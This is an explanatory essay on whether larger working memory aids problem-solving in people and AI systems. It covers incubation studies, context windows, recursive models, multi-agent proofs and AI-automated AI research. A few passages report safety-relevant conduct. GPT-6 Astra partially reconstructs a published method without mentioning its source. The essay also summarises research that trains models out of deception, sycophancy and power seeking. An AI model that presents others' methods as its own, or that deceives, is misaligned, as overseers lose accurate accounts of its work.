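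Rest is probably the weakest explanation for why breaks help, though it is the simplest. If tiredness were the main obstacle, sitting quietly should help at least as much as doing another task, but with word puzzles it helped less. Sleeping during the break doesn't seem to help more than staying awake, either. *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks* reports that 37 per cent of people who slept during the break solved a puzzle about joining nine dots, compared with 26 per cent of those who stayed awake. On a puzzle about moving coins, the sleepers did worse, at 21 per cent against 42. The groups were small, so neither difference is strong evidence. Even if rest does help people, a neural network does not get tired, so a machine would gain nothing from copying it.

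### Whether people solve problems unconsciously

Gilhooly defends Poincaré's explanation, partly with experiments in which people had to do something else immediately after hearing the problem. They had no time to develop a wrong approach that they could forget during the break. They still thought of more uses for everyday objects, and more novel ones, than people who had no break, and they did better than people who took a break after working on the problem.

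Breaks also helped more when people spent them on a different kind of task, such as a verbal task during a break from a spatial problem, or the reverse. This fits the idea that unconscious work uses some of the same mental resources as conscious work, since a similar task would then interfere with it. The forgetting theory predicts the opposite, because a similar task should be better at driving out the wrong idea. Gilhooly and colleagues also checked whether people were consciously working on the problem during the break. If they were, they should have done worse on the other task, but they didn't.

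These experiments are ingenious, but they come from one laboratory and involve small creative tasks. Gilhooly accepts that more research is needed on larger problems. Ritter and Dijksterhuis favour unconscious explanations, but they concede in *Creativity* (2014) that it isn't yet clear why incubation helps.

Unconscious work, if it is real, probably differs from ordinary reasoning. Poincaré noticed that it never supplies the result of a long calculation. Multiplying 364 by 279 requires keeping track of several intermediate results, which Gilhooly thinks takes working memory and therefore consciousness. Unconscious work may instead consist of activity spreading from one idea to associated ideas until an unusual combination comes up. In that case, some problem-solving bypasses working memory, and enlarging working memory would not change it.

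The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the much bolder claim that unconscious thought can handle far more information than conscious thought, so people should make complicated decisions after a distraction rather than by deliberating. If true, this would seriously weaken the argument from working memory, because people could already get around the limit.

In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested whether people choose better after a distraction. They had 399 students read 12 facts about each of four cars or apartments and pick the best one. Each student made one choice after thinking about it and another after three minutes of word-search puzzles. The students chose correctly 58.2 per cent of the time after thinking and 61.9 per cent after the puzzles, not a significant difference. Those who could think for as long as they liked took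 only 23 seconds on average, so the task may not have required much conscious or unconscious thought.

Nieuwenstein and colleagues also pooled 61 results, including their own. Distraction had an average advantage of 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in its favour came from small studies. After a correction for unpublished results, the advantage fell to 0.02, effectively zero. *A critical review and meta-analysis of the unconscious thought effect* (Vadillo, Kostopoulou and Shanks, 2015) found no significant benefit for medical decisions either.

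Some later studies did find support for the effect. *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* (Steindorf, Rummel and Boywitt, 2021) found it in two of three experiments, with 822 people in all. In an experiment in *Not Merely Experiential*, distracted people made better judgments about possible roommates but were no better at choosing one. Overall, it would be unwise to assume people have a powerful unconscious system for weighing many factors at once.

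The evidence about daydreaming has a similar history. *Inspired by Distraction* (Baird, Smallwood and colleagues, 2012) found that people improved more on creative problems they had already tried if they spent the break on an easy task, which let their minds wander, than if they did a demanding task, rested or took no break. *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?* (Murray, Liang and colleagues) found no such benefit in two studies with 443 people. The first study was not an exact repeat, because participants knew what the creative task would be but had not started it before the break.

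In *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025) had 85 people attempt the problems before the break, and found that mind wandering had no significant effect on divergent thinking. The participants had more ideas after the break, but all of them took one, so practice might explain the improvement. Mind wandering may still help with some kinds of work. McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025) report a positive result for writing in *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*.

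### Short of room or short of ideas

The incubation experiments show that people often get stuck on problems well within their mental capacity, and that a break of a few minutes can be enough to get them unstuck. So the fourth step of the argument from human limits, that people who are stuck lack mental capacity rather than a fresh way of looking at the problem, is sometimes false.

But the experiments can't show how often this happens in research, because the problems are so small. The three words in one of Smith and Beda's puzzles fit easily into a working memory of about four items, so people were unlikely to fail because they couldn't hold the problem in mind. An engineer trying to understand ten interacting settings may fail for that reason. After a break, the engineer might see which settings to ignore, but if they all matter, the break won't make them easier to hold in mind.

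### Starting again from nothing

A language model can get stuck on a wrong approach too, because what it has already written influences what it writes next. Its user can delete the failed attempt and start again without a four-hour break, and nothing of that attempt remains to influence the model. If incubation works mostly by clearing away wrong ideas, deleting the attempt gives the model the same benefit with almost no effort.

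The user can also run many attempts at once. If each has a probability *p* of success and they are independent, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem only 5 per cent of the time has about a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. Somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the 20, which is hard in the parts of research that a computer can't check.

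The other difficulty is that the attempts are not fully independent. A fresh start removes only what the model picked up during the failed attempt. All the attempts share any blind spots left by training, so 20 may be hardly better than one. A fresh start also discards anything useful the model discovered. The model could leave notes for the next attempt, but they might bring back the wrong approach, as the old photographs seem to have done for the students.

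### Computation between questions

A model can also use its idle time to prepare for questions. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) separated the background information in mathematics problems from the question. The model first saw only the background, worked out whatever seemed likely to be useful, and rewrote the background to include it. It then received the question and answered it from the rewritten version.

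With this preparation, the models needed about a fifth as much computing after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on a set of school-level problems and up to 18 per cent on problems from a mathematics competition. One of the models, OpenAI's o1, gained little. On the school-level problems, a model that could think at length after seeing the question did slightly better without the preparation. Lin and colleagues suspect the extra material was distracting. Preparation also helped less when the question was hard to predict from the background.

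Lin and colleagues compared preparation with repeated attempts, and gave the latter an unrealistic advantage by counting a problem as solved if any of the answers was right. Preparation generally did better when both used the same amount of computing after the question arrived, but this comparison leaves out the computing done beforehand. The total cost falls only under certain conditions, such as when many questions share the same background. The average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5 with ten questions per background, assuming that computing costs ten times as much when a user is waiting.

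Despite the name, sleep-time compute is more like Wallas's preparation than incubation. The model hasn't failed at anything yet, and it reasons in writing, as it would when answering a question. The results show that a machine can usefully think ahead, which would suit an AI researcher who works with the same code every day, but they are not evidence that a machine benefits from setting a problem aside.

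### Daydreaming for language models

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern proposes a process closer to what Poincaré had in mind. A program would pick two items at random from a large store of facts and ask a language model to find an interesting connection between them. Another model would score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Good ideas would go back into the store, where they could combine with others, and the process would run continuously in the background.

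Gwern started from the premise that language models had not yet made a real breakthrough, perhaps because they never think about anything unless someone asks. The Navier–Stokes proof has since made that premise out of date. But people already knew that problem was important, whereas daydreaming is supposed to find connections that nobody would have thought to look for. An AI system that has to choose its own research directions might need something like daydreaming.

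The essay proposes a design but doesn't test it. Gwern guesses that daydreaming might multiply the cost of using a model by up to 20, because nearly all the pairs of facts it considered would be worthless. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs. At one second per pair, a single model would need almost 16,000 years to check them all, but a million copies could do it in about six days.

Judging the results would be harder than producing them. Suppose one pair in a million leads to a valuable idea, and the critic approves all of these but also one in every thousand worthless ideas. It would approve 500,000 good ideas and about 500 million bad ones. Poincaré faced a similar question about how his own mind selected the few good combinations from all the useless ones. He thought mathematicians do it with a sense of beauty, but that doesn't tell an engineer much about how to build a critic.

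Gwern argues that considering only two things at a time can be enough for difficult research, because a useful pair goes back into the store as a single new item. Larger combinations can then build up gradually, much as chunks do. This fails only if a large combination is valuable but none of the smaller ones inside it looks interesting. A five-way interaction can be like this, because the variables may show no pattern when examined two at a time. Gwern suspects such cases are too rare to worry about. If so, a larger working memory is worth much less than the number of possible combinations suggests. Otherwise, some discoveries will be out of reach for any system that can't take in all the parts at once.

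## What AI systems gained from longer working memory

The largest context windows in language models have grown about 500-fold since 2020. A context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take into account at once, and it is the nearest equivalent to a person's working memory. Nobody has found a way to enlarge human working memory by much, but if its small size holds human thinking back, the effect of larger windows on models should give some idea of how much lifting that limit would help. This is only a partial test, because over the same years developers also made their models bigger and changed how they trained them.

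In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words. By 2025 GPT-5 could take in 272,000, according to *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). In late 2026 several leading models can take in a million tokens, which in English is longer than *War and Peace*. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives that figure for GPT-6 Astra, The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* gives it for Claude Fable 5.2, and NDTV Profit's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 4 Neon With One Million-Token Context Window* gives it for Gemini 4 Neon.

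### How a model uses earlier text

A model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) describes in simple terms. For the current position in the text, the model scores every earlier position, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of what those positions contain. To work out who "she" is in a novel, for example, a model might put most of the weight on a name from forty pages back. Each layer of the network has several attention heads, which do this separately and can pick out different information.

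Attention also gives the model a learned way to determine which items belong together. It compares the current item with each of the others, without going through all the possible groupings.

It still gets expensive. In a text of *n* tokens, a head compares each token with itself and every token before it, which makes

*n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons.

For 1,000 tokens, the number of comparisons is 500,500. For 1,000,000 tokens, it is about 500 billion, so a text a thousand times longer needs about a million times as many comparisons. Most of the model's other work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The comparisons are therefore a small part of the computation in a short conversation, but can be most of it in a very long one. Developers can save money by limiting some heads to recent text, but those heads then can't use anything earlier.

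### Whether the window is a working memory

A model's context window keeps text word for word, without fading. In that respect it is more like written notes than human working memory, which holds three to five chunks. But models have trouble with some of the same memory tests as people.

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that ChatGPT got worse at the n-back task as *n* increased, much as people do. This is odd, because the model can look back at the whole list. Part of the explanation may be that some models were doing the wrong task. According to *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), weak models often answered as if *n* were a different number, while GPT-3.5 tended to start correctly and drift as its mistakes accumulated.

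Gong found that the decline remains even when models stick to the right task. Gong tested 15 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on sequences of 24 letters and measured how well each model separated matching letters from the rest, on a scale where 0 is chance. The median score fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back. Most false alarms came from lures, letters that repeat an earlier one at the wrong distance. At 2-back, the typical model answered "match" to 79 per cent of lures that were one place off, but to only 4 per cent of other non-matching letters.

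Gong then examined the models' internal activity. When a model missed a true match, its most important attention heads had usually attended to the right letter anyway. At 2-back, they attended elsewhere in only 16 per cent of these cases. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could also tell matches from lures almost perfectly, although the model's own answers barely did. So the models had the information but failed to use it. Making the heads focus more sharply raised the score by only about 0.05. Weakening the traces of all the other letters raised it by 0.60, and the largest model then did better at 3-back than it normally did at 2-back.

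This isn't a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know in advance which letter matters. The models were also small by current standards. But the experiment is good evidence that they lacked ways to keep items apart, not room to store them. Gong also trained tiny networks on the *n*-back task. Networks with one layer of attention got worse as *n* grew, while those with two layers did not, so the weakness isn't inherent in attention.

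*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) found a similar weakness in much larger models. The models read a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, and then had to give the latest value of each. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of that number, so going from 4 updates to 40 lowered it about as much as going from 40 to 400. Nearly all the medium-sized models started with perfect scores and ended at zero, while the largest stayed fairly accurate. When the models made mistakes, they usually gave an out-of-date value, and telling them to ignore old values made little difference.

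Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun added updates but kept the text the same length. Models with more parameters did better, but a longer context window made no significant difference. A person couldn't keep 46 changing values in mind either, but could easily do the task with a pencil, just by crossing out each old value and writing the new one.

### Finding a passage and combining many

A common test of a long context window is to hide one fact in a lot of irrelevant text and ask for it. Models became good at this fairly early, which made long windows look more useful than they were. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), which compared different kinds of work on long texts, models averaged above 80 on finding information and on putting passages back in order, but 57.72 on combining meaning from many places and below 49 on keeping track of a consistent state.

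*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer text can worsen a model's performance even if the model has found everything it needs, and warns that tests of retrieval may therefore overestimate progress. *SagaScale* (2026), which asked questions about whole novels, found that performance clearly declined with length in GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also forgot simple instructions about how to format the answer, though following them takes no reasoning.

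Zhang and colleagues suggest that how much of its context window a model can use depends on how the work a task requires grows with the length of the text. A model searching for one phrase has only one thing to find, however long the text is. The Oolong benchmark is harder because the model has to classify nearly every entry in a long list and then add up the results. GPT-5 scored 44 per cent on it with 131,000 tokens of text. Zhang and colleagues also made a version called OOLONG-Pairs, in which the model has to consider nearly every *pair* of entries. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on that version with only 32,000 tokens, less than an eighth of its window.

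So GPT-5 could hold the whole list and still be almost unable to relate its parts to one another. People have much the same problem with a chart of a five-way interaction, which they can see in full but not grasp. *Oolong* (2025) adds that even strong models may plan their reasoning badly on dense material and reach the limit on how much they can write before answering.

The newest models do much better on at least some of these tests. One test places eight identical requests in a long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one, so the model has to tell very similar items apart. On conversations of 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores 73.8 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. NDTV Profit reports that Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.2 per cent on GraphWalks, in which a model has to follow links through a network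 that fills much of its context window. These scores are strong evidence that models can do more than look things up in long texts. They don't show that the weakness on OOLONG-Pairs has gone, because following a few links is easier than comparing every entry with every other.

### Writing things down

Developers have also found several ways to get more out of a context window of a given size. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) offers a useful way to think about them, in which a rule selects the part of the complete record so far that the model sees at the next step. The methods differ mainly in that rule.

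The simplest method is written reasoning, in which the model can see everything it has written. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token, so a long calculation won't fit into one step. But it can write down intermediate results, read them back through attention and continue, like a person doing long multiplication on paper. Developers now give models a lot of room to write. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Google raised the output limit from 64,000 tokens to a million for Gemini 4 Argon, and that Claude Opus 5.5 can write up to 300,000.

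These figures measure how much space models have for reasoning, and it is hard to say how much of the benefit comes from the space itself. Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason well in writing, so the models with the most space have usually had the most training in using it. Written reasoning also adds to the text that can confuse a model. Wang and Sun tested some models that reason in writing, and these also got worse as the updates accumulated.

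Notes saved in files last longer than a model's context window. Anthropic tested their effect by having its models play the card game *Slay the Spire* with and without note files. The files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as they improved that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Both models had the same kind of memory, so most of the difference presumably came from what they chose to write down and whether they acted on it later.

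When a context window fills up, the model usually replaces the old text with a summary and carries on. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed. A researcher needs to know that to avoid trying the same fix again. GPT-6 Astra can therefore keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out.

### Models that call themselves

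The most elaborate method is to let a model call copies of itself on parts of a text. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the full text stays in a programming environment outside the main model's context window, and the main model receives only the text's length and a short sample. The model writes code to inspect the text, split it and send pieces to other models. It then stores their answers and combines them with more code.

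*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a related design, in which a call opens a separate context for a subproblem, returns only the answer, and discards the intermediate work. This saves space much as a chunk does and has the same drawback. If two subproblems affect each other in a way the main model didn't account for, neither call will detect it.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' scores for GPT-5, out of 100. They used a smaller, cheaper model for the summaries, which may have lowered the scores in the summary column. The file column is for OpenCode, a coding agent that could read the text from a file.

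| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | With summaries | Text in a file | Calls, one level deep | Calls, up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a body of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Questions that draw on 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Oolong | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
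| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the 1,000 documents, GPT-5 alone scored zero because the text didn't fit in its context window. Simply putting the text in a file overcame nearly all of this limitation. On Oolong, the text did fit, and every method gave a fairly modest gain.

OOLONG-Pairs is the most interesting row because its text fitted easily in the window, yet GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing. Summaries didn't help, as you would expect when the answer depends on almost every entry. Calls made a large difference, but Zhang and colleagues found that the programming environment without calls still raised the score to 43.9. Much of the gain therefore came from letting the model write a program. Once it has worked out what each entry is, a few lines of code can go through all the pairs without missing any.

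OOLONG-Pairs had only 20 questions and Oolong had 50, so small differences in the table mean little. The method also suits problems in which someone can say in advance how the parts combine. A researcher who doesn't know which of a network's settings interact can't yet write the program that combines the parts.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Using a team of agents is another way around the limited context window, because each agent has its own. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents built a working prototype of an operating system in eight days, and that 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Both jobs are easy to divide among agents. For example, an agent proving one step of a theorem needs the exact statements of the steps it relies on,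 but not their proofs.

The Navier–Stokes problem was harder to divide up because nobody knew what the solution would look like. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the problem was solved. The company began training a new model on August 28. On September 1, after rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, its researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups to prove that a smooth flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

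The researchers also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on one of these, the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, and proved that their solutions can break down. This result persuaded the researchers to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler result. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and share them with other groups. Partway through, they also switched the agents to a version of the model with further training. A group of about 10,000 agents using the shared insights found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check a formal version.

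In the process, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Across 10,000 agents, that averages 13 million tokens and 270 messages each, or about three messages an hour. The average agent wrote enough to fill a million-token window about 13 times, and the whole team wrote enough to fill one 130,000 times. No agent could have seen more than a tiny part of the work at once, so the effort depended on agents and researchers picking out the few things worth passing on.

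It also depended on people's earlier work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had found a way to combine an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their method needed a force that wasn't smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions, and the agents found a way around this. The article also reports a dispute over credit with Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had used AI models, including OpenAI's, to prove related results. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released.

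The case shows that many agents working together can produce mathematics that people had tried and failed to produce for decades. It is less clear how much memory, in any form, contributed. GPT-6 Astra already had a million-token window, and OpenAI says it made the attempt partly because the new model had performed much better than earlier ones. The Euler result, which needed only about 100 agents, also suggests that the model mattered a lot. But the group that succeeded had the benefit of what other groups had learned. To separate the effect of the model from that of memory, OpenAI would have had to give the same problem to 10,000 agents running an older model and to a handful running the new one. It reports neither experiment.

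OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated the cost at several million dollars. A company could easily afford that for an important step in designing a successor. But a computer can check whether the 130 billion tokens produced a valid proof, and most design work can't be checked that way.

### What came from room and what came from training

The fifth step of the argument from human limits was that AI systems with a longer working memory solve harder problems. This is clearly true of problems whose material didn't fit in a shorter memory, such as questions about a thousand documents or a large body of code. It is much less true of problems that require a system to combine information already in its working memory.

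GPT-3 is perhaps the simplest evidence against a strong version of the argument. Its window of 2,000 tokens was some 500 times larger than a working memory of four items. If the size of working memory were the main difference between ordinary and brilliant thinkers, GPT-3 should have been a formidable researcher, but it wasn't. The comparison is rough because a token is usually much smaller than a human chunk, but no reasonable adjustment would make that prediction correct.

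The clearest later gains also came with changes in the model. On texts of the same length, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8. Claude Fable 5 benefited more from its notes than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 examples to train a small model, with 8 billion parameters, to examine a text and call itself, and its scores on their four tasks rose by a median of 28 per cent. The text and the tools stayed the same, so this gain must have come from training.

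The extra room still matters. A model can't learn to use a million tokens until engineers give it a window that long, and a skilled model with a window of 2,000 tokens couldn't read most of the code it was supposed to improve. Room and skill each seem to make the other more useful. An engineer who enlarged a human-level system's working memory should therefore expect a small gain at first and a larger one after further training, provided somebody knows what to train it on.

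A larger window might even make a system less likely to form deep abstractions. Genewein and colleagues discuss computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form such abstractions partly because they can take in and communicate so little. A machine that can read everything may have less need to find the simple idea behind it. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text seems to give models many human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

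### Learning that lasts

As context windows have grown, it has become more obvious that deployed models are also limited by their frozen parameters. People who work on something for a year get better at it, but whatever a model learns on the job exists only in its context window and its files. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the clear practical limitations of current models.

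Notes are a poor substitute for this kind of learning. Steve Faloon could repeat about 80 digits because long practice had changed what he noticed when he heard them. Someone with a written description of his method would still have needed most of that practice. Similarly, an agent can record that a certain change to a network failed, but it has to find the note, read it and reason about whether it applies to a new idea, while an experienced engineer might see right away that the idea has the same flaw.

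The notes also pile up. An agent that kept writing at the average rate of the Navier–Stokes team would produce over 300 million tokens in three months, enough to fill a million-token window 300 times. The agent could search its notes, but it would have to know what to search for.

Further training can put such lessons into the parameters, and machines would have a large advantage if they could do this continuously. Genewein and colleagues note that identical copies could share parameter updates directly, so that what one copy learned would improve them all. They caution that watching someone else's experience isn't always enough to learn how to make decisions. But even a partial solution would let a thousand AI researchers share what they learn in a way no human team can, since a human expert can't hand over twenty years of judgement to a new colleague. For now, what agents learn on a long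 project usually gets into a model's parameters only if the developer trains a later model on it.

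## How much of AI design AI can now do

A system can design its successor only if it can do all the work involved. The research group Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in a leading AI company's research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how much of it current AI automates. The main steps are choosing a question, forming an idea, writing the code, running the experiments, judging the results and deciding what to build on. AI systems now do most of the coding, and they can run experiments for days with very little help. They are much less reliable at the other steps, and people disagree about how much that matters.

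### Writing code

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, gives the most detailed company figures. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that go into production and works out which came from Claude. Its leaders' earlier public estimates of 90 per cent or more included scripts and experimental code. In an October securities filing, the company put Claude's share of its code contributions in September at over 90 per cent.

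The code also works more often than it used to. On the most open-ended programming tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Claude succeeded 76 per cent of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session, and counts it as a success only if the user didn't have to correct the work. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time and found the obscure debugging flag responsible in about two hours. This would usually take two or three days.

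The effect of all this on the speed of AI research is harder to estimate. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Lines of code measure quantity, and some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But without Claude the company would probably have left the errors unfixed, so the fixes didn't speed up the development of the next model by four years.

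Writing code was also never the whole job. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 per cent of the week writing code and the rest on planning, reading and checking. If the code now appeared instantly, the engineer would get through the same work

1 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.7 times as fast,

however many lines came out. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a person instead of a processor. Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

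Asking staff how much AI helps them gives a lower figure than counting lines of code. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of Anthropic's research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. OpenAI offers even less direct evidence. In a statement quoted by thezvi in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, the company said the share of its research computing that goes to coding models grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI cautions that such numbers do not measure research progress.

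Measuring AI's share of research work would be more useful than counting lines of code, and Anthropic has tried to do so. It estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on how well they can tell who led a piece of work. Even if the estimate is right, Claude's share of the progress may be smaller than its share of the work, because people may be handing over the easiest work first.

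### Running experiments towards a fixed goal

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold figure depends on how wasteful the starting code was, so nobody should expect a real training run to speed up that much. Comparing the models with each other and with the human researcher is more informative, and on this task the models are clearly superhuman.

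The nanoGPT speedrun is a public version of the same kind of test. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by 18 models, some lasting eight days. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists Prime Intellect's agents among those that have beaten expert human performance. A start-up called Recursive has also set records on this and two other benchmarks with an automated research system, according to a press release from Amazon, which supplies its computing. The finishing time alone doesn't show whether a record came from many small adjustments or from a deep idea, like the new training algorithm called Muon, with which human contestants cut the time by 21 per cent in 2024.

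In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of agents a research problem instead of a program to speed up. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that the agents managed to close:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does by itself and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of it in about a week. The AI agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. They devised every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies sell, which is a serious shortcoming for anyone hoping to use such methods on a successor.

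### Methods that beat those of 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that agents can find good training methods. The study covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves differently from how its makers intend. They included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and answering disguised harmful requests. Public tests already exist for all ten, so the agents always had a score to aim for.

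Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes on a single chip. It saw its score and tried again. The agents also shared a forum and a leaderboard. They couldn't copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a result didn't count if the trained model got significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

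The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result, combined over three to five tests with a geometric mean. This makes it hard to do well by improving on one test alone. Closing 50 per cent of the gap on one test and 2 per cent on another has an ordinary average of 26 per cent, but a geometric mean of

√(0.50 × 0.02) = 0.10, or 10 per cent.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

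The comparison favoured the agents. The researchers each submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, whereas the agents could keep revising theirs. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Luck can't explain everything, though, because the leading methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and those Chen and colleagues chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues treat the result as a case for dividing the labour rather than as a direct contest. They suggest that people build the tests, agents produce promising methods and people refine them.

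The agents were not especially inventive. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that already dominated the literature. But a language model that scored both agent and human ideas for novelty rated the human ideas no higher. When two other agents had to keep proposing methods until that model rated one novel enough, the resulting methods scored at least as well as the usual ones on the main tests. In open-ended conversations, the novel method for power seeking did much better than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy did worse.

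In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, another, slightly more capable Anthropic model. This version had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had produced about 2,400 training examples that brought Opus to 65 per cent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The version that Anthropic released, after full training, scored 72 per cent.

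This is about as close as any published experiment comes to a model working on its own successor. But Sonnet could only write training data, and the training improved Opus's behavior, not its capabilities. Sonnet had no part in the work that had already made Opus the more capable model.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test that Epoch AI ran. The agents had to invent a way of training a language model that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The first two models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

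On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch compared the methods at similar training times. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

More recent models probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, so for them the task was closer to remembering a method than inventing one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, though it didn't mention where the method came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO, gave up after several bad results and submitted something else. No model matched the original paper. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

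However, SDPO set a high bar, because it worked well enough to become a paper and most ideas that human researchers try do not. Nobody gave a human team the same 3,000 hours and starting point, so the test can't show that the models are worse than a typical researcher. But the models couldn't produce a good new method on demand, as designing a successor would sometimes require.

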